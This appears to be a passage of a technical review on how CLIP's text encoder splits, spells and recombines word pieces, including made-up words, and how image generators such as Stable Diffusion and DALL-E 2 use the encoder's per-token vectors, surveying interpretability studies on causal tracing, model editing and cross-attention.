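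Two features of the method limit what we can learn from it about pieces of words. Before training, Chefer and colleagues cut the vocabulary to the 5,000 tokens that CLIP rates closest to the average of the concept's images, mainly to remove punctuation and other meaningless tokens. A fragment with a weak or mixed meaning would have little chance of passing that filter. The experiment also tests the encoder together with the generator, which had its own training on captioned images. A token's effect also depends on the tokens mixed with it. By itself, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw a video-game character of that name, but in the mixture for "bridge" it joins the two ends of the bridge.

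### Tokens that come with baggage

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides some practical evidence on which tokens are free of associations. The method teaches an image generator a new subject by retraining it on three to five pictures with captions such as "a [V] dog", where [V] identifies this particular dog. The best identifier is one that the generator does not yet associate with anything.

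Ordinary words such as "unique" did poorly, because the model first had to detach them from their usual meaning. Ruiz and colleagues advise against random strings such as "xxy5syt00", because the tokeniser may cut even a new string into single letters and digits, for which the generator already has strong associations. They found that such tokens often have much the same weakness as common English words.

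DreamBooth makes each identifier by picking one to three rare tokens from the vocabulary and turning them back into text. For Google's Imagen generator, it uses tokens of at most three characters, numbered between 5,000 and 10,000 in the vocabulary of Imagen's T5 text encoder. Those numbers don't carry over to CLIP, which has a different vocabulary.

According to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024), the earliest version of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion used the string "sks". Even this rare string may already have had a meaning, because SKS is also the name of a Soviet rifle that training captions could have mentioned. By the chain rule, a few captions are enough to move an embedding row that nothing else moves, so a rare token whose captions nearly all describe the same thing could have a sharper association than a common one. The DreamBooth work records practical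 experience and did not measure this directly.

Retraining can also attach unwanted associations. *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a model trained with short captions such as "a photo of [V] dog" tends to learn distractors from the reference pictures, such as a background or a style. In one example, the retrained model kept a dog on a couch although the prompt specified a lake. Captions that also described the surroundings led to pictures that matched the prompt better.

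### Why spelling comes along with meaning

CLIP's text encoder reads tokens, so it has no direct access to letters. It receives "cat" as the number 2368, which doesn't indicate that the word contains a *c*, an *a* or a *t*. CLIP still learns a good deal about how its tokens are spelled because of the images it trains on.

Many images on the web contain writing, and the caption often repeats it, as when a book cover is captioned with its title or a shop sign with the shop's name. The loss rewards any feature that separates the right image from the others in the batch, and the written words do this very well. For a surname or a new brand name, they may be the only feature that does. The loss pushes the embedding of such a caption towards an image embedding that includes the look of the letters, and backpropagation passes this push on to the embedding rows of the caption's tokens.

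In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues counted how often words in a caption also appear in its image. They ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images that OpenCLIP uses for training. Of 1.99 billion images, 1.08 billion (55%) contained some text. In 664 million, a third of the total, the picture contained at least one word from the caption. About 15% of all caption words appeared exactly in their images, or about 30% allowing for recognition errors.

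These figures probably overstate how often captions matched text in the pictures used to train OpenAI's own CLIP. LAION-2B includes only pairs that OpenAI's model scored above 0.28, and that model already favoured pictures with matching text. OpenAI has not published its training pairs, but Conceptual 12M, a smaller collection assembled without CLIP, had text in 37% of its images, and 6% of its caption words appeared exactly in the pictures. Even at these much lower rates, 400 million pairs would give CLIP many examples of how words are spelled.

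Lin and colleagues also measured how much the text in images matters to the trained model. When they painted over the text in LAION images, the average cosine between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas of similar size elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from the missing words. At CLIP's scale of 100, the difference between 0.326 and 0.297 divides a caption's odds of being matched to the image by about 17.

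To test the cause, they trained new CLIP models on 12 million pairs each. A model trained only on images without text reached 37.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 31.4% for one trained on a random selection and 12.9% for one trained only on images with text. The model trained only on images with text was the best at matching a picture of a written word to the word. Because everything else about the training was the same, this is the most direct evidence that spelling comes from writing in the images. A larger model, trained on 107 million pairs without detectable text, averaged 0.16 when comparing written words with their pictures, against 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP. It also did worse on ImageNet, with 52.6% against 63.3%, but it had about a quarter as much data.

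### Spelling without meaning

The ability extends to strings that have no meaning. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) rendered 20,000 nonsense strings of three to eight random letters as pictures of text. When CLIP had to pick the right string for each picture from all 20,000, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 76% for 20,000 real words. When it had to pick the right picture for each string, it scored 79% for nonsense and 91% for real words. Guessing would succeed once in 20,000 tries. CLIP had almost certainly never encountered most of these nonsense strings in training, so the text encoder must have worked out their appearance from their pieces.

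Materzyńska and colleagues went on to ask whether spelling and meaning are separate in the shared space. They trained two projections, matrices that keep some directions of the 512-dimensional space and discard the rest. The "learn to spell" projection keeps what helps to match written strings. The "forget to spell" projection keeps what helps to recognise objects and ignores any writing on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with about 20,000 candidates in the two matching tasks:

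| Task | CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7 | 50.4 | 0.2 |
| Name it when a random string covers part of the photograph | 33.0 | 40.6 | 0.1 |
| Match a picture of a real word to the word | 76.3 | 1.4 | 91.9 |
| Match a picture of a nonsense string to the string | 61.9 | 0.1 | 88.2 |

The separation is nearly complete. Spelling needs few dimensions, since matching worked best with only 64 of the 512. In a test on photographs of objects with misleading labels, CLIP named 49.4% of the objects correctly, and the "forget to spell" projection raised this to 77.2%. Because the projections operate on the finished embeddings, they show that an output vector keeps spelling and appearance in different directions, but not whether the rows of the table do the same.

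CLIP's image encoder links written words to the things they name to some extent, placing a picture of the word "playground" closer to photographs of playgrounds than would be expected by chance. Materzyńska and colleagues replaced ImageNet's class names with pictures of the written names, so that images were compared only with images. The encoder still labelled 10.6% of photographs correctly, about a hundred times the rate of guessing.

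The encoder can therefore pass on both what a made-up word's pieces picked up from their training images and how its letters look. Materzyńska and colleagues saw the effect of the letters when they used CLIP to steer an image generator. Strings such as "vfnpcd" were more likely than real words to produce pictures with writing in them, possibly because the strings had no other visual content.

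## How the encoder combines the pieces of a word

A word that the tokeniser splits into three pieces enters the text encoder as three vectors. CLIP compares images with only one vector per text, so the encoder's layers must combine the pieces. Several groups have traced words through the encoder, but they disagree about whether a word's visual content is stored in one place or builds up over many layers.

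### What one layer does

Let *x<sub>m</sub>* be the vector at position *m* as it enters a layer. The layer updates it first by attention and then by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$y_m=x_m+W_{out}\sum_{i\le m}a_{mi}\,W_v\hat x_i,\qquad x'_m=y_m+\mathrm{MLP}(\hat y_m)$$

A hat means that the layer has rescaled the vector to a standard size. The weights *a<sub>mi</sub>* come from the match between the query *q<sub>m</sub>* = *W<sub>q</sub>x̂<sub>m</sub>* and the keys *k<sub>i</sub>* = *W<sub>k</sub>x̂<sub>i</sub>*, where *d* is the number of values in each:

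$$a_{mi}=\frac{e^{q_m\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{j\le m}e^{q_m\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

A real layer runs several of these attention heads side by side, and *W<sub>out</sub>* combines their results. Both sums stop at *m*, which makes the attention one-way. The MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention can combine the pieces of a word. Attention and the MLP both add to the vector instead of replacing it, so the row that a piece started with remains part of the vector unless a later layer cancels it.

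### A word in three tokens

CLIP's tokeniser cuts "bozuman" into three pieces, probably bo, zu and man·. As a prompt on its own, the word takes up five positions:

| Position | Token | Can attend to | What its vector can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | 0 | nothing in the text |
| 1 | bo | 0–1 | bo |
| 2 | zu | 0–2 | bo, zu |
| 3 | man· | 0–3 | the whole word |
| 4 | end token | 0–4 | the whole text |

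Suppose that in the first layer the query of man· scores 1, 2, 2 and 0 against the keys of the start token, bo, zu and man· itself (the numbers are invented). The exponentials of these scores are about 2.7, 7.4, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 15%, 40%, 40% and 5%. The layer mixes the four tokens' value vectors using these weights and adds the result to the row for man·, and the MLP then transforms the sum. After this single layer, the row for man· can hold information specific to the combination bo-zu-man.

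The end token can collect the same pieces in the same layer, without going through man·. If information can either stay where it is or move to a later position in each layer, it has 364 possible routes from bo to the end token over 12 layers. Of these, 286 pass through man· and 78 bypass it. The count doesn't measure how much information each route carries, but it shows that the encoder could either assemble the word at the word's last token or leave it in pieces for the end token to collect.

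The end token gathers most of what the text is about. *Padding Tone* (2025) compared pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 made from the encoder's full output with pictures it made from the end token's vector alone. The average CLIP-Score, which uses CLIP's own cosine similarity to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, was 0.33 for the full output and 0.31 for the end token alone.

According to *CLIP Tricks You* (2026), the end token puts 68% of its final-layer attention on the start token and strongly favors it in every layer after the first. The start token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same in every text, and attending to it adds no information about the words. The paper concludes that this hinders the end token from capturing meaning. However, the end token may have collected most of what it needs before the final layer, and small attention weights can still matter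 if the value vectors they multiply are long.

### Damaging a word and repairing one state

Causal tracing tests directly which internal states a picture depends on. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which uses the 12-layer text encoder of a CLIP ViT-L model. They compared three kinds of run:

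1. In the clean run, the system generates an image from a caption such as "A photo of an apple in a room".
2. In the damaged run, the researchers add random noise to the embedding of the subject, here "apple", and the image no longer fits the caption.
3. In each restored run, the noise stays, but the researchers copy one state from the clean run: the result of one attention or MLP layer at one token.

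A restored state matters if restoring it makes the image fit the caption again. Basu and colleagues measured the fit with CLIP-Score, using a threshold based on people's ratings of ten prompts for each type of caption. They used 168 captions that put an object in a place, 560 that named an artist's style, 560 that gave an object a colour, and a set about animals doing things.

The first attention layer was the only one of the encoder's 24 layers (12 attention and 12 MLP) that restored the image, and it did so only at the subject's last token. This held for objects, styles, colours and actions. In the generator's network, the effects spread over many layers. Earlier work on language models such as GPT-J had found facts mainly in the middle MLP layers.

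Most of the objects in the captions have short, common names such as "dog" and "fork". CLIP probably stores these as single tokens, so the result for them doesn't show how it combines the pieces of a word. But the result was the same for artists' names such as "leonardo da vinci", which do cover several tokens. This suggests that CLIP combines the pieces at the last token, the only one within a word that can attend to all of it, and does so at once.

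When the subject is a single token, the experiment's design also favours an early layer. The noise enters at that token's position, and each attention layer can carry it to later positions, so a repair at the original position works best before the noise has spread.

### An edit that follows from the tracing

If one layer controls the subject, changing that layer should change the subject. Basu and colleagues tested this by rewriting the matrix *W<sub>out</sub>* in the first attention layer. In one example they replaced "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal". Let *k<sub>i</sub>* now stand for the vector at the last token of the old phrase just before *W<sub>out</sub>* acts on it, and *v<sub>i</sub>* for the output that the original matrix *W′<sub>out</sub>* gives for the new phrase. The edited matrix minimises

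$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_{out}k_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W_{out}-W'_{out}\rVert^2$$

The first term swaps the outputs, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, without any training:

$$W_{out}=\Big(\lambda W'_{out}+\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_ik_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{N} k_ik_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

For a single pair, this simplifies to

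$$W_{out}=W'_{out}+\frac{(v-W'_{out}k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+k\cdot k}$$

Any other phrase, with vector *k̃* at that point, receives the same correction multiplied by *k·k̃* / (*λ* + *k·k*). The edit therefore affects other phrases in proportion to how much their vectors overlap with the edited phrase's vector.

The calculation takes less than a second and is about a thousand times faster than methods that retrain the generator. Editing the phrase "President of the United States" lowered the average CLIP-Score with the outdated answer, Donald Trump, from 0.28 to 0.23 and raised the score with Joe Biden from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing the styles of 50 artists at once lowered the score with their names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same edit in any of the other eleven attention layers had no useful effect.

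An edit that removed Van Gogh's style also worked for the misspelling "van gog", as expected if the two spellings have overlapping vectors. It failed for "Starry night painting", and Basu and colleagues link this failure to the phrase sharing no tokens with "Van Gogh". Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers report no such failure for "Dutch artist with one ear", which also shares none. The unedited model may not have associated that phrase strongly with the painter.

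### How the effect of "no" moves to the end

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) followed the word "no" through CLIP's text encoder. They used images that each came with a true and a false sentence differing only in that word, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They added "some" to the sentence without "no" so that both had the same number of tokens.

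This version of causal tracing adds no noise. The researchers ran the sentence without "no", but replaced its state at one layer and one position with the state from the negated sentence. When the negated sentence is the false one, the effect of layer *l* and position *p* is

$$\mathrm{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{S_{c}-S_{c}^{*lp}}{S_{c}-S_{f}}$$

where *S<sub>c</sub>* and *S<sub>f</sub>* are the image's similarity scores with the true and the false sentence, and *S<sub>c</sub><sup>\*lp</sup>* is the score with the true sentence after the replacement. A value of 1 means that swapping this one state changes the score as much as adding "no" to the sentence.

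Nearly all of the effect was at the position of "no" from the embeddings through layer 3. At layer 4, it dropped sharply there and appeared at the last two positions, the full stop and the end token. Those two positions shared the effect through layer 7, and no position accounted for more than 60% of it. From layer 8 on, the effect was at the end token.

The attention weights fit this account. One head in layer 4 attends from the full stop to "no" much more strongly than to "some", and most of the other heads that react to "no" are also in the early layers. Only 8% of heads showed a clear difference. When the negated sentence was the true one, the first token of the subject also had a visible effect, strongest in the middle layers.

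The tracing results come from the 150 or so sentence pairs on which CLIP was right by a clear margin. CLIP chose the right sentence in only about two thirds of all cases, compared with half for guessing. The attention patterns were much the same when CLIP was wrong, so they don't explain its successes. Quantmeyer and colleagues also changed only one state at a time, which can miss effects that depend on two positions together.

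"No" is a single token with a grammatical role, and a noun with visual content may behave differently. But if a split word took the same route, its last piece would have about three layers to collect information from the earlier pieces before that information moved to the end of the text.

### Pictures from unfinished layers

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) generated images from the encoder's intermediate layers. They took the vectors at all positions after a given layer, applied the encoder's final rescaling step and passed the result to the image generator. They did this at every fourth layer for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, with four images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a 24-layer text encoder from the OpenCLIP project's ViT-H model, and DeepFloyd uses Google's T5-XXL. Ten annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4V answered about 66,000 questions on whether the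 images showed what the prompt described.

One experiment compared common animals, such as the kangaroo, with uncommon ones, such as the dik-dik, a small antelope. Toker and colleagues counted an animal as common if its Wikipedia page had at least 1,500 visits a day and as uncommon if it had fewer than 800. They checked that the common names also appeared more often in LAION's captions. Common animals could be recognised in pictures made from as early as layer 8, while accurate pictures of uncommon ones came mostly from the top layers. These results are for T5, because the main results describe Stable Diffusion only where it behaved differently.

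The two systems differed for uncommon animals. With T5, the pictures showed some animal, then a mammal, and finally the right species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already closely resembled the final animal, and later layers mainly refined it. CLIP seemed less gradual than T5 in these examples, but the annotators' answers for Stable Diffusion showed a pattern similar to T5's.

In Stable Diffusion, when a prompt had two nouns, the first usually appeared in the pictures at an earlier layer than the second, whichever was grammatically dominant (58% against 24% in one group of prompts and 55% against 28% in the other). This is consistent with one-way attention. With T5, whose tokens attend in both directions, the grammatically dominant noun tended to appear at an earlier layer.

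Uncommon names may also need more layers because they have more pieces. "Gerenuk" and "babirusa" are unlikely to be single tokens, and CLIP's tokeniser splits "dik-dik" at the hyphen. But the uncommon list also includes ordinary words such as "pike" and "herring", and the common list includes two-word names such as "Komodo dragon". The comparison was not designed to separate the effect of rarity from that of the number of pieces.

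The method can also miss information that is present in early layers. The generator was trained on the encoder's final output, so a meaningless picture from layer 4 may only mean that the information is not yet in a form the generator can use.

### One place or a gradual build-up

Toker and colleagues present their result as evidence against the view that a model stores each fact in a specific layer. The works they argue against include *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023), an earlier study from their own group. *ReFACT* edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 by rewriting one MLP layer of its text encoder, again at the last token of the subject. The method searched for an MLP output vector at that token that would make the end token's vector for "The Prince of Wales", for example, resemble the one for "Prince William". It then changed the MLP to produce that vector.

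On a set of 100 such edits, 93% of the images showed the new person or appearance, compared with about 1% before editing. The edits worked best at layer 7 for this set and at layer 9 for another. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only the first attention layer matters, since both studies used the same generator.

| Study | Text encoder | What the researchers changed | Where the effect appeared |
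|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 | CLIP ViT-L | Added noise, then restored one state | First attention layer, last subject token |
| Arad and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L | Rewrote one MLP layer | Layer 7 or 9, last subject token |
| Quantmeyer and colleagues | CLIP, 12 layers | Swapped in one state from another sentence | At the word up to layer 3, at the end token from layer 8 |
| Toker and colleagues | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Drew pictures from unfinished layers | Close to the final animal from the first meaningful picture |
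| Toker and colleagues | T5-XXL | The same | From general to specific over many layers |

Part of the disagreement comes from the models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer systems in a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They found the single decisive state in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder. They conclude that such a state arises only when a CLIP text encoder works alone. Both tracing and Diffusion Lens find T5 more spread out than CLIP. The absence in SD-XL is harder to interpret, because a repair in one of its two encoders may leave the damage in the other.

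The choice of intervention matters at least as much. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, causal tracing identifies one decisive early state, yet Diffusion Lens shows pictures that keep improving over many layers. These results are compatible because restoring a state in the first layer brings the image back only because the remaining layers then process the repaired signal as usual. The experiment shows that the word's content passes through that point, but not that the visual knowledge is stored there or that the later layers contribute nothing.

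The tracing studies also differed in what they copied. Basu and colleagues restored the output of a single attention or MLP layer, while Quantmeyer and colleagues replaced the whole state at a position, which includes everything earlier layers had added. A whole state should stay influential until its content has moved elsewhere, so the effects Quantmeyer and colleagues found extend over more layers.

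Successful edits are weak evidence of where a model stores knowledge. Quantmeyer and colleagues avoided editing for this reason, citing work on language models in which being able to edit a fact in a layer did not mean the model stored it there. An optimised vector, like the one Arad and colleagues used, can steer the output from any layer that still influences the end token. The same caution applies to Basu and colleagues' edit of the first attention layer. The edit's failure in the other eleven attention layers is more informative, but they did not try it on the MLPs that Arad and colleagues changed.

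On balance, the evidence suggests that CLIP starts combining the pieces of a word early and finishes gradually. The first attention layer matters for getting a word's content into the network, the content moves towards the end token around the middle, and later layers refine it. It is still unclear how much of a split word comes together at its last token before the content moves to the end token.

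### How language models rejoin split words

Researchers have studied this last question much more closely in language models, which also use one-way attention. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Meta's 32-layer Llama2-7B. They took words the model normally receives as one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the original word. By layer 15 this was true for more than 80% of the words. With typing errors instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

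Words that are always split into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore inserted the vector of the last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word from this one vector in up to 64% of cases. It could not reproduce about 23% of the words with a vector from any layer, so the model does not always combine the pieces successfully.

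The researchers found two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, after which this attention falls by up to 90%. The MLP layers then add the vector of the full word. When the researchers removed the roughly 5% of MLP updates that matched the full word, recovery fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference.

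Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a sign of the same process in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained simple classifiers to recover the current and preceding tokens from a vector inside Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b. The classifiers worked well for most tokens in the early layers, but at the last token of a split word, such as "northeastern" (n, ort, he and astern), the information about the pieces rapidly disappeared. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as the model overwriting the pieces with a representation of the word. The pattern is far from universal, since when they searched for it to list a model's hidden vocabulary, they missed more than 98% of the split words in the texts.

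Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the joining of word pieces in Llama2-7B to layer 1. Attention there carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, passing it from piece to piece if necessary, and the MLP combines the signal with the last piece's embedding. That layer is close to the first attention layer that Basu and colleagues identified in CLIP.

CLIP's text encoder has less reason than a language model to join the pieces of a word, however. A language model has to predict the next token at every position, so having the complete word at its last piece is immediately useful. CLIP's training loss uses only the end token, so its encoder could leave the pieces separate, and there is some sign that it often does. *Follow the Flow* (2025) studied prompts for SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with CLIP text encoders, and found that 55% of the words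 and names had no single token whose vector was enough to draw them. When there was such a token, it was usually the last one in the word or name.

### Sparse autoencoders and made-up words

A sparse autoencoder might show whether CLIP represents a split word as a unit. This small network approximates a vector *e* as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, *e* ≈ Σ *z<sub>ρ</sub>f<sub>ρ</sub>*, with at most *K* nonzero weights *z<sub>ρ</sub>*. Ideally, each entry *f<sub>ρ</sub>*, called a feature, stands for one concept. A feature that was active at man· in "bozuman" but not in "woman" or "human" would be evidence that CLIP joins the pieces of "bozuman" into one word.

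Little of this work has looked at CLIP's text encoder. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that researchers have trained most such networks for CLIP only on its image encoder. When they trained the networks on the shared image-text space instead, most features responded only to images or only to texts.

Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, trained a sparse autoencoder inside the text encoder of an image generator to remove concepts from the generator's output. Each token's vector is a separate training example. For a name of several tokens, such as "Bill Clinton", they take each feature's highest value at any of the tokens, keep the features with the largest values, and discard those that ordinary concepts also activate. This is enough to remove a concept, but taking the highest value over all the tokens doesn't show whether a feature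 belongs to one piece or to the whole name.

These experiments used real objects, artists, animals, public figures and the word "no". None traced a made-up word through CLIP's text encoder, and Feucht and colleagues list plausible invented names as an untested case even for language models.

The nearest test is another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, who cut 10,000 English words into tokens and shuffled the pieces to make nonwords, keeping each piece in a typical place, so that "ing" stayed at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords by Llama2-7B's vector for the last piece. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the vector for the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61%, which suggests that the signal depends on the complete word. Nonwords that look like plausible English gave a similar result.

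Like "uccoisegeljaros", these nonwords join pieces of real words, but the experiment tested only whether the model distinguishes them from words, not what meaning it assigns them. The method of Quantmeyer and colleagues could test this in CLIP. One would replace a piece of "uccoisegeljaros", restore states from the original string one at a time, and see at which token the similarity to pictures of birds returns. If it returned at the last piece, the encoder would be treating the string as one word. If it returned only at the end token, the similarity would come from pieces that the encoder had never joined into a word.

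## How image generators read the encoder's output

The position where the encoder assembles a made-up word affects the picture only if the image generator uses the vector at that position. DALL-E 2 mainly uses CLIP's single embedding of the whole text, while Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each of the 77 token positions. Both are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network uses the text to help predict the noise in the picture.

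### One embedding for the whole text

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe the design behind DALL-E 2. A network called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, and a diffusion model called the decoder turns that embedding into a picture. For a picture *x*, a caption *y* and an image embedding *z*,

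$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

The prior models *P*(*z*|*y*) and the decoder models *P*(*x*|*z*,*y*). The prior takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding, generates two candidate image embeddings, and keeps the one whose dot product with the text embedding is larger.

The system can also run without the prior, because CLIP's training places a text embedding near the embeddings of matching images. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on a small version by giving the decoder the text embedding as if it came from an image. The pictures were reasonable, but the FID worsened from 7.99 to 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16. The prior may also help explain why nonsense produces clean pictures. It was trained to output the embeddings of real images, so its output should be close to the embedding of a plausible image even when the caption means nothing.

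DALL-E 2's decoder also receives text through a second encoder, inherited from GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator. The decoder takes in the CLIP embedding as four extra vectors alongside this encoder's output. Ramesh and colleagues kept the second encoder hoping it would help with things CLIP handles badly, such as which adjective belongs to which noun, but found that it helped little. Even so, a made-up word may affect DALL-E 2 through this encoder as well as through CLIP.

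In one test, a decoder drew new pictures from CLIP's embedding of a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP gave "iPod" 99.98% of the probability and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, but the decoder mostly drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding still contained information about the apple, although CLIP's scale factor of 100 had reduced the probability of "Granny Smith" to almost nothing. A made-up word's rank among candidate labels is therefore an unreliable guide to what a generator will draw.

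### Cross-attention

Stable Diffusion follows the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They inserted cross-attention layers into the network that predicts the noise. The attention inside CLIP's text encoder connects positions of one text, whereas cross-attention connects the picture to the text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

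$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

- *z<sub>t</sub>* is the picture at step *t*, in a compressed form and still noisy.
- *φ*(*z<sub>t</sub>*) holds the network's current description of the picture, with one row for each small patch.
- *τ*(*y*) is the text encoder's output for the prompt *y*, with one row for each position. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it has 77 rows of 768 numbers.
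- *W<sub>Q</sub>*, *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>V</sub>* are matrices that the generator learns in training. They produce the queries *Q*, the keys *K* and the values *V*.
- The division by √*d* and the softmax work as in the text encoder's attention, turning each patch's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The softmax yields a table of weights *M*, where *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of text position *j* for patch *i*. Patch *i* receives the average of the 77 value vectors, weighted by row *i* of *M*. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) mapped these weights and found that the patches showing a bear had high weights for the token "bear". They also made a ball more or less fluffy by multiplying the weights for "fluffy" by a constant.

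Nothing in the formula groups tokens into words. The three pieces of "bozuman" supply three separate rows, and a patch can use any of them. It can also use the rows for the start token, the end token and the padding that fills the sequence to 77 tokens.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the start token gets more than 90% of the attention weight on average, according to *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its vector is the same for every prompt, so differences between prompts can affect the image only through the other tokens, which share the remaining weight.

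The generator compensates by amplifying the prompt's effect, a procedure called guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt, *ε<sub>y</sub>*, and once with an empty prompt, *ε*<sub>∅</sub>, and combines the two:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\epsilon_{y}-\epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

A common value for the guidance scale *w* is 7.5. If a made-up word shifts the prediction slightly towards birds, guidance makes that shift 7.5 times as large. This is one reason a weak association in the encoder can still produce a clear picture, although guidance amplifies unintended associations by the same factor.

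*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) examines how much of a picture's meaning the generator adds itself. The researchers trained simple regression layers to predict attributes of objects from Stable Diffusion's internal states, and compared the predictions with human annotations. The predictions worked because of CLIP's text encoding, not the denoising, during which the attributes became harder to tell apart. The paper describes the diffusion process as a visual decoder for meaning that CLIP supplies. If so, the encoder largely determines what kind of thing a made-up word will depict, though the study tested attributes of familiar objects.

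### Pictures from single positions

*Follow the Flow* tested which of the encoder's vectors can produce a picture of a word. The researchers encoded a whole prompt, kept the vector at one position, and replaced all the others with vectors from a text made only of padding. They generated images from the result and asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether they showed the word's object. Its answers agreed with human judgements about 93% of the time. The test covered 3,891 nouns, names and adjectives from 1,053 prompts.

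The main results come from FLUX.1-schnell, which takes its per-token vectors from T5. In 89% of cases, at least one token was enough by itself to draw the item. In "pelican", which T5's tokeniser splits into pe, lic and an, only lic produced the bird. In items of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens were not enough by themselves, and most of these were not needed. Removing them cut the share of prompts that the picture failed to match from 16.5% to 13%.

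CLIP instead concentrates much of a prompt's content in the end token. In SDXL-Turbo, 55% of items had no single token sufficient to depict them, and most single-token pictures were abstract or unrelated to the item. Pictures made from the end token alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full output. *Padding Tone* reports a similar result for Stable Diffusion XL, where the average CLIP-Score fell only from 0.34 to 0.30 when the end token was the only source of information. *STEDiff* (2026) also found that a single end token is enough to generate a similar image.

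The 55% figure probably understates the strength of CLIP's word vectors. When the researchers isolated a word, they also replaced the end token's vector, which usually contributes most to the picture, with one from a text without content. They acknowledge that this makes their method less effective for CLIP.

Swapping vectors between prompts avoids that problem, because every position keeps a vector from a real prompt. Yi and colleagues swapped the end tokens within each of 1,000 pairs of prompts. The pictures tended to follow the end token, especially in shape, although some information from the original words remained. In one example, the prompts were "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", and each picture showed the object from the prompt that supplied its end token.

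Yi and colleagues also found that the text acts mostly in the early steps, when the overall shape forms. Later steps fill in texture mainly from the picture itself. Dropping the prompt for those steps hardly changed the images and cut computation by more than 25%. A made-up word therefore has to establish its subject early, after which the network can add convincing feathers or fur without the text.

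None of these tests used made-up words, and *Follow the Flow* excluded misspellings and rare words. But many ordinary words have no sufficient vector of their own in CLIP, so a made-up word, which the encoder has never processed as a unit, probably depends on the end token at least as much as they do.

### Padding and copies of the end token

When a prompt is short, padding fills most of the 77 positions. *Padding Tone* tested whether padding affects the picture in six generators, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The researchers replaced either the words or the padding with vectors from a text containing only padding, then compared the resulting pictures with the originals.

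Stable Diffusion 2 produced almost the same pictures without the padding as with the full encoder output, and the padding alone produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. When developers had trained the text encoder together with the generator, the padding did carry meaning. A likely reason for the difference is that a frozen encoder was never trained to store anything useful for image generation in the padding.

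FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use padding differently. They replace cross-attention with joint attention, in which text positions and image patches attend to each other, so the text vectors change as the picture forms. The padding can then store information during generation. When the researchers kept only FLUX.1's padding throughout generation, the average CLIP-Score was 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for an empty one. For a prompt describing a raccoon asleep in a cosy living room, the picture made from the padding kept the cosy style but otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

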